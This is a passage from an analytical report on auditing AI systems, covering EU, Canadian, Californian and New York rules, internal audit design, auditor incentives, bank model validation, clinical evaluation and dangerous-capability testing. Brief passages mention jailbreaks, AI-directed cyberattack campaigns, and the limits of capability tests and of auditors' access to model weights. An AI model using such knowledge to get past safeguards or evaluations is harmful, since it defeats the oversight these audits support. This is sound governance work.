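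The Commission will probably struggle to judge whether internal control works, since the main evidence will be documents that providers wrote about themselves. National authorities could draw a random sample of completed self-assessments and have notified bodies repeat them. If the results often differed, the Commission would have grounds for extending the stricter procedure. Repeating the assessments would also give notified bodies some of the experience they lack.

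A provider may also decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document that decision and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so most hiring filters should remain subject to the high-risk rules.

### Medical devices and other products

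Medical-device law sorts products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their purpose and risk. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, and a notified body is normally involved from class IIa upwards. Software belongs in class III if it informs medical decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm. The manufacturer of class III software can have a notified body assess its quality management system and technical documentation. Alternatively, the notified body can examine a representative specimen of the device, in which case a separate procedure covers production.

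The AI Act adds its own requirements to whichever procedure the manufacturer uses. In the original version, the examiner had to look at the AI system's documentation but not at the quality management system, unless the product law already required that. Jacobs and colleagues considered this a serious gap. They also objected to the Commission's proposed remedy, which added the quality management system but dropped the technical checks, so that in some cases an examiner could have approved the organisation without testing the system. The final text requires the technical checks, an assessment of the quality management system, and later surveillance. The law now requires a much closer examination of AI in medical devices than of AI that rejects job applicants.

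Custom-made medical devices are another gap, because they need no third-party assessment unless they are class III implants. The AI Act treats a product as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires third-party assessment, so custom-made diagnostic software can fall outside the high-risk rules even where an error could kill the patient. Jacobs and colleagues want this corrected urgently, but the 2026 amendment did not correct it.

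Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that adding high-risk AI to the product does not remove this option. But the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No manufacturer can do that yet, because only one standard has been published. Machinery now follows its own law instead, and the Commission must add comparable requirements to that law by August 2028.

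Emergency triage is listed in Annex III, but the hospital triage model may also be a medical device, and before the amendment it was unclear which procedure applied. The medical-device procedure now applies, so a notified body is likely to examine the model. The amendment does not expressly specify which starting date applies, so a careful vendor would prepare for December 2027.

There may not be enough notified bodies when the AI Act's product rules begin, and a hospital could then wait for a useful device merely because nobody is authorised to assess it. Bodies that already assess medical devices can assess the AI in those devices for now, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules begin. Some member states are late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of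 Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

### Canada grades the review, California qualifies the auditor

Article 43 of the EU AI Act mostly offers a choice between assessment by the provider and assessment by a notified body. Canada and California have adopted approaches between these two, although California's rule covers cybersecurity, not AI as such.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions about people. Before launch, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I covers decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and Level IV covers those with very serious and irreversible effects.

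The level determines how much peer review the system needs. Level I systems need none. At Levels II and III, the department consults at least one qualified expert, and at Level IV at least two. The expert may come from a government institution, a university, a research organisation or a contractor with relevant expertise. Alternatively, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The department has to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before it puts the system into use.

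This is a form of expert control, and unusually, outsiders can read the result. Its strictness sensibly depends on how severe and how reversible the harm would be. But the department scores its own questionnaire. The levels correspond to quarters of the maximum score, and a department with enough safeguards can deduct 15 per cent. A system that scores 80 per cent therefore drops from Level IV to Level III and needs one expert instead of two. The safeguards may well justify that, but the department no longer has to consult the second expert, who could have questioned them. The directive also does not require the reviewer's approval before launch.

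California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require cybersecurity audits from businesses that earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing personal data, and from larger businesses that handle a great deal of it. The auditor may be an employee. The regulations set conditions on the auditor's position instead:

- The auditor must be qualified, must follow the accepted standards of the profession and must be free to reach conclusions without influence from the business.
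- The auditor must not have helped to build or run the cybersecurity programme under examination.
- The head of an internal audit team must report to an executive who has no direct responsibility for cybersecurity, and that executive must also decide the auditor's pay and evaluate their performance.
- Findings must rest mainly on documents, tests and interviews, and not on management's assurances.

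These conditions would improve the EU's internal control a good deal at little cost. They prevent engineers from auditing their own work and the head of security from setting the auditor's bonus. They still fall short of the definition of internal audit used here, because the auditor can report to an executive instead of the board. Even an executive with no responsibility for security may want the company to avoid an expensive repair. The rule has no track record yet, because the largest businesses have until April 2028 to complete their first audit and the smallest have until 2030.

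### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post the results and notify candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditor cannot have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

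The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and the filter passes 200 women and 300 men. The selection rates are 20 and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. To reach the usual US threshold of 0.8, the filter would have had to pass 40 more women. Auditors make the same calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations with sex, such as Black women. If the tool scores people instead of passing or failing them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

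The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.67 has complied with it. Any further action is left to others, such as a rejected applicant who sues under discrimination law and could find the figure useful.

The information can mislead when numbers are small or when data are pooled. If only ten women and ten men apply, and two women and three men pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 1. The city lets an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' data, provided the employer contributed its own data or has not used the tool before. Suppose one employer's filter passes 20 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, while another's does the reverse. If each employer has the same number of applicants, half of them women and half men, the pooled rates are both 25 per cent. The audit then reports a ratio of 1, although the ratio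 at each employer is 0.67.

Few applicants saw an audit in the law's first year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices about the use of a tool from 13 (3.3 per cent). These figures are dated, but the reason nobody could interpret them still matters. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a condition the researchers called "null compliance".

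Employers have a lot of room to decide whether the law covers their tools, because it applies only to those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and a small change to them may take a tool outside the law. If an employer gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 per cent and the CV 25 per cent, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the first two weights to 37.5 per cent each, the tool no longer outweighs the interview and may fall outside the law, though it affects applicants almost as much as before.

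This discretion also skews which audits are published. Almost all the impact ratios in the reports that the students found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor ratio also has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since the fines start at $500 and publishing a ratio of 0.67 might cost far more in court. Suppose 100 employers each use one such tool, and 60 of the tools have good ratios. If 30 per cent of the employers with good ratios publish them, and 5 per cent of the others do, the public sees 18 good audits and two bad ones, so 90 per cent of the published audits look fine when only 60 per cent of the tools have good ratios. Published audits are therefore weaker evidence about the tools when employers can opt out more freely.

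For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law left key terms unclear, including which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor, so vendors, employers and auditors decided among themselves. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a tool. Auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about what their job was. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each problem was, but the problems explain how a firm could hire a conscientious auditor, follow the law and still tell applicants very little.

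The city's enforcement did not make up for this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. These potential violations come from too few companies to give a rate for the whole city, but they show that a second examiner can find much more than the first.

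The department had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The students had encountered the same problem.

Lawmakers could simply require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims that the law does not apply, to explain why. Failing to declare would then be a violation in itself. The EU partly does this by making providers register even those Annex III systems that they consider exempt, but its self-assessments will lack the outside auditor that New York requires. The EU's registration rule and New York's outside audits would work well together.

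The record may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, now that it has more funding and staff. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. More inspectors will catch employers that ignore the law, but not those that have lawfully arranged to fall outside it.

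### Large online platforms

The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act are far broader than New York's. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo these audits and pay for them. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which range from handling reports of illegal content to assessing the risks of its recommendation algorithms. These audits now matter more for AI because the European Union's 2026 amendment treats such a platform's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits as the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that are part of it, although the Commission's AI Office can still investigate those systems.

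The independence rules are stricter than New York's. An auditing firm cannot sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It must also show technical competence and expertise in risk management. But the platform still chooses and pays the firm.

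The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must do so with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it will not.

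The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. Some auditors reached negative conclusions, so being paid by the platform evidently did not prevent them from criticising it. The overall grade is not very informative, because a platform that fails one duty out of fifty receives the same "negative" as one that fails thirty. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful for comparing platforms.

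Even those are hard to compare, because in the first round auditors often tested against definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had written. Many duties in the Act are vague. For example, a platform must deal with reports of illegal content in a timely and diligent manner, but the Act sets no general deadline. The Commission's audit rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

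Suppose one platform aims to decide 90 per cent of reports within ten days, and another aims to decide 95 per cent within one day. If each meets its own deadline in 93 per cent of cases, the second platform fails while the first passes, even though the second is faster. A platform that understands this will set easy targets, and even a fully independent auditor with full access would give it a good grade.

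The auditor needs some benchmark, and in the first year the platform may have been the best source for one, since it knows best what its systems can do. By now the Commission has reports from many platforms and could publish a minimum for each measurable duty, such as a deadline for the most common kinds of report. Until it does, an auditor should state who wrote each benchmark and explain why meeting it would satisfy the law. If the auditor cannot explain that, the auditor should conclude only that the platform met its own target, not that it complied with the law.

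## Carrying out an internal audit

The largest platforms write many of the benchmarks for their own audits. In an internal audit, the company usually writes the criteria too, and it also employs the auditors. Much of the procedure is therefore meant to stop managers from deciding what the auditors examine or what happens to their findings. The example is again the invented lender with the loan-scoring model.

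### From the charter to the follow-up

The board first approves a charter that sets out the auditors' mandate and rights of access. It then appoints a chief audit executive, who must not report to the head of credit or to anyone else who builds or runs the lender's models. The IIA's current Global Internal Audit Standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, the profession's British body, so an older charter probably needs review.

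The auditors next list everything they could audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez and colleagues start from a risk and list the controls meant to keep it from causing harm. Suppose the risk is that the lender's model refuses creditworthy people from certain districts. The controls might be a fairness test before release, a manager's approval, a monthly check of approval rates by district, and the handling of complaints. The auditors could audit each of these. They should also go through purchase records, because departments forget to declare tools they have bought, such as a CV filter in human resources.

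The auditors then rank the candidates, usually by likelihood and impact. If the lender scores each from 1 to 5, an unfair loan model might get 4 × 4 = 16 and a document-search tool 3 × 1 = 3. Gomez and colleagues put audit effort where *residual risk*, the risk that remains after controls are applied, is highest. This is standard practice, but it can mislead a new audit function, because a low residual risk may only mean that managers trust controls nobody has tested. Until someone has audited a control, it is safer to rank the risk as if the control did not exist.

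The chief audit executive turns the ranking into an audit plan, with the timing, staff days and information needed for each audit, and the board approves the plan. A sample plan that Gomez and colleagues drew up for a frontier AI developer allots 100 days to an audit of the tests for cyberattack capabilities and 80 days to an audit of incident response. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter.

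During fieldwork, the auditors check whether a control is well designed and whether it operates as designed. The lender's policy might require a manager from outside the credit team to approve each new version of the model. If that manager receives only accuracy figures, the control is poorly designed, because the manager cannot tell from them whether the model is unfair. If the manager is supposed to receive fairness results but signs without waiting for them, the control is well designed but isn't operating as intended.

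Each finding in the report needs a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response, a named owner and a deadline. In one invented finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes conversation logs before investigators can use them, so nobody can establish what caused an incident. The auditors recommend keeping the logs of flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. A manager's message that the problem is solved is not enough to close a finding, so once the deadline has passed, the auditors should open a recent incident file and check whether the logs are there.

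### Examining one system with SMACTR

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for auditing a single system before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The method is called SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors judge the system against the company's own AI principles, such as fairness or privacy, because there were few agreed standards to use instead.

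| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents produced |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map; report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | Audit checklist, alongside the engineers' model cards and datasheets |
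| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results; ethical risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs with the engineers | Mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

A *model card* describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a *datasheet* describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. The auditors decide what to test using the list of possible failures, called a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a technique borrowed from aerospace. In the risk analysis chart, they then rate each failure by its likelihood, which they estimate from the tests, and its severity, which they take mostly from the impact assessment and the interviews.

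Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors realise it may fail for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, and test it with images chosen to confuse the model. The company can then retrain the model on more varied pictures and make the feature optional. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A missed case could end in a child's death, and a false alarm could break up a family, so the company may have to cancel the project. Cancelling is realistic before launch, but much less so once an agency depends on the tool.

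The two cases show how the method works, but they are not evidence that it catches more faults than ordinary testing. SMACTR also sets no pass mark, such as how much worse a model may work for one group than for others. Raji and colleagues only suggest that the field develop thresholds, as safety engineers have. They also allow auditors to write missing development documents themselves, which seems unwise because the same auditors then have to judge what they wrote. It would be better for the engineers to write the documents late and for the auditors to report that they were missing.

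### Scope, staff, timing and access

Gomez and colleagues divide the design of an internal audit function into four choices. They had frontier developers in mind, but a lender has to make the same choices. For scope, a company can choose one of three levels or combine them.

| Level | What auditors would examine at the lender | How fast findings go stale | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether scores predict default and treat groups alike | Fast | High |
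| System | Access rights, logs, monitoring, the ability to restore an old version | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who approves a release and what the board learns about it | Slowly | Low |

Findings about models go out of date fastest because engineers keep changing the models, and a test result describes only the version tested. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major frontier models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, three more would come out before the next yearly audit. A rule about who approves a release, by contrast, may stay the same for years. A model can also become less safe without being changed, as users discover new *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round its safeguards) or better prompting brings out abilities that the evaluators missed. Similarly, a loan model can become less reliable when a recession changes who defaults.

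Governance audits cost little and stay useful for a long time, but they are not enough on their own. In 2017, the US credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it left a known software vulnerability unrepaired, and attackers used it. System-level audits are also incomplete, because they can show that a company would notice a jailbreak but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

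The next choice is who will do the audit, since few people know both auditing and machine learning. An in-house team knows the systems and keeps sensitive data inside the company, though outsiders may feel that the company is judging its own work. An outsourced team is quick to set up and brings an established method, but requires sharing the most data outside the company. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which an in-house chief audit executive keeps control of the plan and hires specialists for particular audits. The lender could bring in a statistician for three weeks a year. A company can also switch arrangements later. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced the whole function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

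Internal auditors usually audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing the riskiest areas every three or six months after a serious incident, or if a company wants more assurance than usual. When something unexpected comes up, they suggest a rapid review of six to eight weeks, which gives only limited assurance. Software can run some checks continuously with less disruption to the engineers, but someone then has to audit that software. For example, it can raise an alert when someone releases a model without an approval on file.

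Revising the audit plan takes far fewer resources than doing more audits, because it mostly requires the chief audit executive's time. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November, it had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work, so an audit plan fixed in January 2025 would have been out of date by the end of the year.

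The last choice is how much access to give the auditors. Internal auditors normally have unrestricted access, but some material is dangerous if it leaks, above all a frontier model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose tiers of access. Generalist auditors would get read-only access to policies and governance records. Technical evaluators could examine weights and test logs, but only in a *clean room*, a computing environment with no outside network and no way to copy data. A company can also limit an examiner's time and number of queries, as OpenAI did when it let the safety evaluator Apollo Research inspect its models' hidden reasoning.

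Restrictions on access limit what the auditors can conclude. Without interviews and incident records, they can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether anyone follows it. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Without technical information, the auditors can give no real assurance about the model itself. If the company withholds any of this information, the auditors should offer limited assurance at most and list in their report what they did not see.

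### What 59 clean files show

Auditors rarely have time to read every file, so they draw a sample. Suppose the lender made several hundred decisions last year to release a new version of a model, and its procedure required an independent test and a signature each time. An auditor picks 59 of these decisions at random and finds no breach.

If 5 per cent of all the decisions had breached the procedure, each one picked would have had a 95 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that all 59 were clean would have been

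0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

or slightly less than 5 per cent. A higher breach rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the decisions breached the procedure. With 58 files the figure would be 5.1 per cent, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports this claim.

The sample is poor evidence about rarer breaches. If 1 per cent of decisions breached the procedure, more than half of such samples would be clean, and the auditor would need 299 clean files to rule out a rate that high. Finding one breach among the 59 files raises the upper limit on the breach rate from 5 to about 8 per cent. The auditor must not swap that file for another, even if the breach has a reasonable explanation.

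The calculation is valid only if the auditor, not the credit team, picked the files and the list was complete, since releases that nobody logged are outside the sample. The auditor must also recognise every breach. An auditor who overlooks half of them can only conclude that the rate is below about 10 per cent. The percentage also counts all breaches equally, although one untested release could do more harm than twenty missing signatures.

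A clean sample doesn't show that the procedure is good, either. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its rules, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the rules are enough to control the risk. If the lender's required test measures only accuracy, the credit team can follow the procedure for all 59 models and every one could still be unfair. Checking more files won't reveal this flaw, so someone has to examine the procedure itself.

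### Signs that an internal audit has failed

Managers seldom forbid an audit, since narrowing it is easier. The head of credit might suggest leaving out an outside vendor's model while the contract is being negotiated, which could take all year. A gap between the plan the board approved and the audits that took place is a sign of such narrowing, especially if a high-ranking system was dropped or the auditors looked only at its policies. Only the board should be able to remove an audit from the plan.

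Managers can also press auditors to soften their findings. A draft might report that the lender released four models without a fairness test, while the final version mentions "scope to strengthen" testing. Managers sometimes correct mistakes in a draft, so a change isn't proof of pressure. But if auditors often rate findings as less severe in the final report than in the draft, without new evidence, they are probably giving in. The chief audit executive can help the board spot this by sending it a list of every changed rating and the reason for the change.

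Repeat findings suggest that nobody is acting on the reports. The same fault appears year after year with a new deadline, or a manager closes it by "accepting the risk" without the authority to do so. An overall closure rate can hide this problem. A lender that closes 18 of 20 findings has a closure rate of 90 per cent, even if the two still open are the only severe ones. The board should ask for the age of each open finding, with the severe ones listed separately.

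Auditors may also end up reviewing their own earlier work, particularly if the company recruits them from its technical teams. The evidence that this biases them is weaker than one might expect. In *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design?*, Church and Schneider found that internal auditors who had helped to design a control system were still objective about its faults. A rule that keeps auditors away from their recent work is still sensible, because it takes little effort in a team of any size and a refused applicant cannot tell which auditors are objective.

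### Pay, careers and reporting lines

Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2017) ran the best-documented experiment on internal auditors' incentives, reported in *Incentives for dishonesty*. They recruited 95 internal auditors at two professional conferences in Germany. Each participant had three minutes to find the ten wrong sums in a list of 30, then received another participant's sheet and the correct answers, and reported that person's score. For 50 of the auditors, these reports determined how much money people received.

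When their pay did not depend on the other person's score, these 50 auditors reported accurately on average. When two auditors competed and only the better one earned money for points, they reported scores that were 22 per cent too low. When two auditors shared their earnings, the reported scores were 16 per cent too high. Most of the auditors (29 of 50) told the truth in all three rounds. Adding up sums is very different from auditing a credit department, and the participants knew that misreporting would have no consequences. But the effect went in the expected direction under both pay schemes, and Balafoutas and colleagues (2020) found it again among students.

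Shared earnings resemble a company bonus, which many internal auditors receive. In a survey that Balafoutas and colleagues cite, more than half of 450 internal auditors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland had variable pay. This pay depended on the company's success in 43 per cent of cases and on the audited unit's results in 8 per cent. Tying pay to the audited unit's results is hard to defend, because the auditor loses money by finding a fault.

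The evidence on company-wide bonuses is mixed. *The effect of incentive-based compensation on internal auditors' perceptions of objectivity* (Omar and Stewart, 2015) reports an experiment in which bonuses tied to company performance affected auditors' objectivity, but found no evidence that bonuses for individual performance did. In a survey that the Journal of Accountancy reported in 2014, however, internal auditors with profit-based pay were, if anything, more willing to suggest writing down an asset, which would reduce profits. People answering a survey risk nothing by being strict, so the experiment probably deserves more weight. A company can avoid the problem by paying its auditors a fixed salary.

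*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) found that 172 experienced internal auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when they reported to the board's audit committee than when they reported to management. This is surprising because internal audit is supposed to be safer when it reports to the committee. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to bring bad news to the committee, perhaps because they expected it to confront their managers, who could then make their lives difficult.

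The auditors' next job may matter as much as the reporting line. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) tested 79 internal auditors on a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about an investment. The reporting line made no significant difference to their risk assessments where internal audit was not a training ground, but where it was, auditors who reported to senior management leaned towards management's view. Auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management. The committee did not get the harsher verdict in the earlier experiment either.

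Auditors should still report to the board, because otherwise managers can withhold findings from it. But this does not protect the independence of an auditor who hopes to work for the head of credit in two years. The lender should not promote auditors into teams they have recently examined, and its board should meet the chief audit executive often enough that reporting bad news becomes routine.

### Can access make up for weaker independence?

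Internal auditors can examine material that outsiders rarely see, such as training data and intermediate versions of a model. People who defend internal audit often argue that its weaker independence hardly matters because insiders see so much more. But Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and they regard internal audit as only one part of a wider system of checks.

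The illustrative figures from the earlier cost model suggest that internal auditors' access only partly makes up for their findings being corrected less often. In that model, internal audit leads to the correction of 40 per cent of serious faults, against 54 per cent for a third-party audit. Internal auditors who found every fault would still get only 50 per cent corrected, because half of what they find is never corrected. With its correction rate at 40 per cent, internal audit does better only if the third party finds fewer than about 44 per cent of faults.

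The result also depends on which faults the lender wants to correct. If it corrected 90 per cent of the faults found that cause bad loans, internal audit would deal with 72 per cent of all such faults, far more than the third party would. If it corrected only 30 per cent of the faults found that lead to unfair refusals, internal audit would deal with 24 per cent of those. Access is therefore a good substitute for independence only where the company's interests coincide with the public's.

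The experiment with the sums supports this. Every auditor had the other person's sheet and the correct answers, which is better access than any real auditor gets, and some still misreported when it paid. Incentives can also affect what auditors look for. In *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, an Emory University thesis on auditors in general, those who had been reminded of their intrinsic motivation for the job searched for more evidence against the conclusion their incentives favoured. Holding auditors accountable to professional standards made no detectable difference. An auditor with a stake in the result may therefore have full access to the records and still not look for evidence against the conclusion they prefer.

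Raji and colleagues point out that the documents from an internal audit can later serve as evidence for an outside one. For this, the company has to keep the drafts, the withdrawn findings and the original risk ratings along with the final report. Otherwise the outside auditor receives only the version that management was willing to accept.

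## Using expert controls

An outside auditor with the full file of an internal audit can establish whether the company followed its procedures, but the model may still be bad even if it did. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that identifies dog breeds. Its code has no bugs, but it never checks that the picture shows a dog, so it may assign a breed to a cat. An auditor comparing the development records with company policy might miss this fault, while a specialist would find it immediately by testing the program with a picture of a cat.

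Expert controls test both whether a system is sound and whether its makers followed the rules. The four main forms differ in what the expert sees and whether the expert can stop a release.

| Form | The expert | What the expert sees | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation in banks | Quantitative specialists who did not build the model | Data, assumptions and results, though often less for a model bought from a vendor | Yes, if the bank grants it |
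| Clinical evaluation in hospitals | Clinicians and statisticians | Patients' records and outcomes | Usually advisory |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Specialists in fields such as biology or cybersecurity | The model's answers and actions, sometimes its internals | Only if the developer has promised to act on the results |
| Review of individual outputs | A professional who could have done the task | One output and, ideally, the material behind it | For that output only |

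### Model validation in banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, told banks how to check the models they use for lending, pricing and risk. The guiding principle of their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, is "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them corrected.

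Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. At the lender, a validator who earns a bonus on every loan has the wrong incentives, and one who has never worked with credit data lacks competence. A validator lacks influence if the head of credit can ignore their reports, however good the statistics are.

Validators examine the model's design, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose the lender's model predicted that 100 of 2,000 approved borrowers would default, and 130 did. If defaults are independent, chance will seldom produce a gap of more than about 20, so the validator should look for a cause, such as a recession or a change in who applies. A procedural audit might confirm only that someone ran the comparison on time and signed it. The comparison can't reveal unfair refusals, though, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant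 would have repaid.

Under SR 11-7, validators had explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings to more senior people. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to forbid or tightly restrict the model's use until the deficiencies were fixed, and to reject a model that couldn't be fixed. The regulators also suggested judging validators' influence by cases in which their work had changed a model or its use, which is a better test than reading their job descriptions.

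The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, they kept effective challenge, and they still describe validation as something that generally happens before a model's first use. Most of the other changes loosened the regime:

- The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- Each bank decides how often to review a model, where SR 11-7 had called for at least one review a year.
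- A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, if it considers extra controls.
- Failure to follow the guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

The regulators also left out generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender is a large bank, its scoring model is therefore still in scope, but a language model that reads applications and recommends a decision is not. One argument for leaving such models out was that validators cannot compare free text with outcomes as easily as they can compare predicted and actual defaults. A commentary in American Banker accepted that the old framework didn't fit these systems but objected that the regulators had not replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said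 the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Tolomia (2026) reported that by June both regulators were raising AI in every routine bank examination, mostly to gather facts.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the US government's new name for AI. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however technically sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. Banks still have to guess which answers are good enough when examiners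 use the framework's list of questions about generative AI.

### Clinical evaluation and monitoring in hospitals

A hospital needs to know whether patients do better when staff use a system, and even an accurate system may not improve their outcomes. The best evidence comes from randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 15,965 patients of software that read electrocardiograms and warned the physician if a patient was at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in the warning group had died, against 4.3 per cent of the others, or about one death fewer for every 143 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients classified as high risk, which makes it more plausible that the warnings were the cause.

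In another of the review's trials, testing the model alone could have misled a hospital. Fifty physicians worked through diagnostic cases, and their median score was 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports the same pattern for GPT-4, which did well on its own but did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning.

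A trial covers one version of a system in certain hospitals, so clinicians and statisticians have to keep monitoring it after launch. Monitoring is difficult because a useful warning can make the model look inaccurate. Suppose the triage model predicts that 100 patients will deteriorate, and prompt treatment prevents this in 40 of them. The records then appear to show 40 false alarms. To avoid this mistake, the monitors need to know what treatment each patient received, or to compare wards that have the model with wards that don't have it yet.

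A physician can disregard a model's warning about one patient, but the hospital's management usually decides whether to keep the model. Before launch, management and clinicians should agree on which results would lead management to withdraw the model, because withdrawal gets harder once staff depend on it.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers of frontier models use specialists to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. These specialists may be the developer's employees, contractors or outside evaluators. They often try to measure what a person could do with the model that they could not do without it. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the first developers to publish safety frameworks planned to use the results. The developer identifies a threat, chooses tests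 for the relevant capability and sets thresholds for the results. It has to add safeguards if the results pass one threshold, and if they pass a "red line" it has to pause development or release until it has made the system safe.

A successful test shows that the model has the capability, but a failed test is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 independent attempts will all fail, and an attacker may try thousands of times. The specialists' report should therefore state how many attempts they made and how much help they gave the model.

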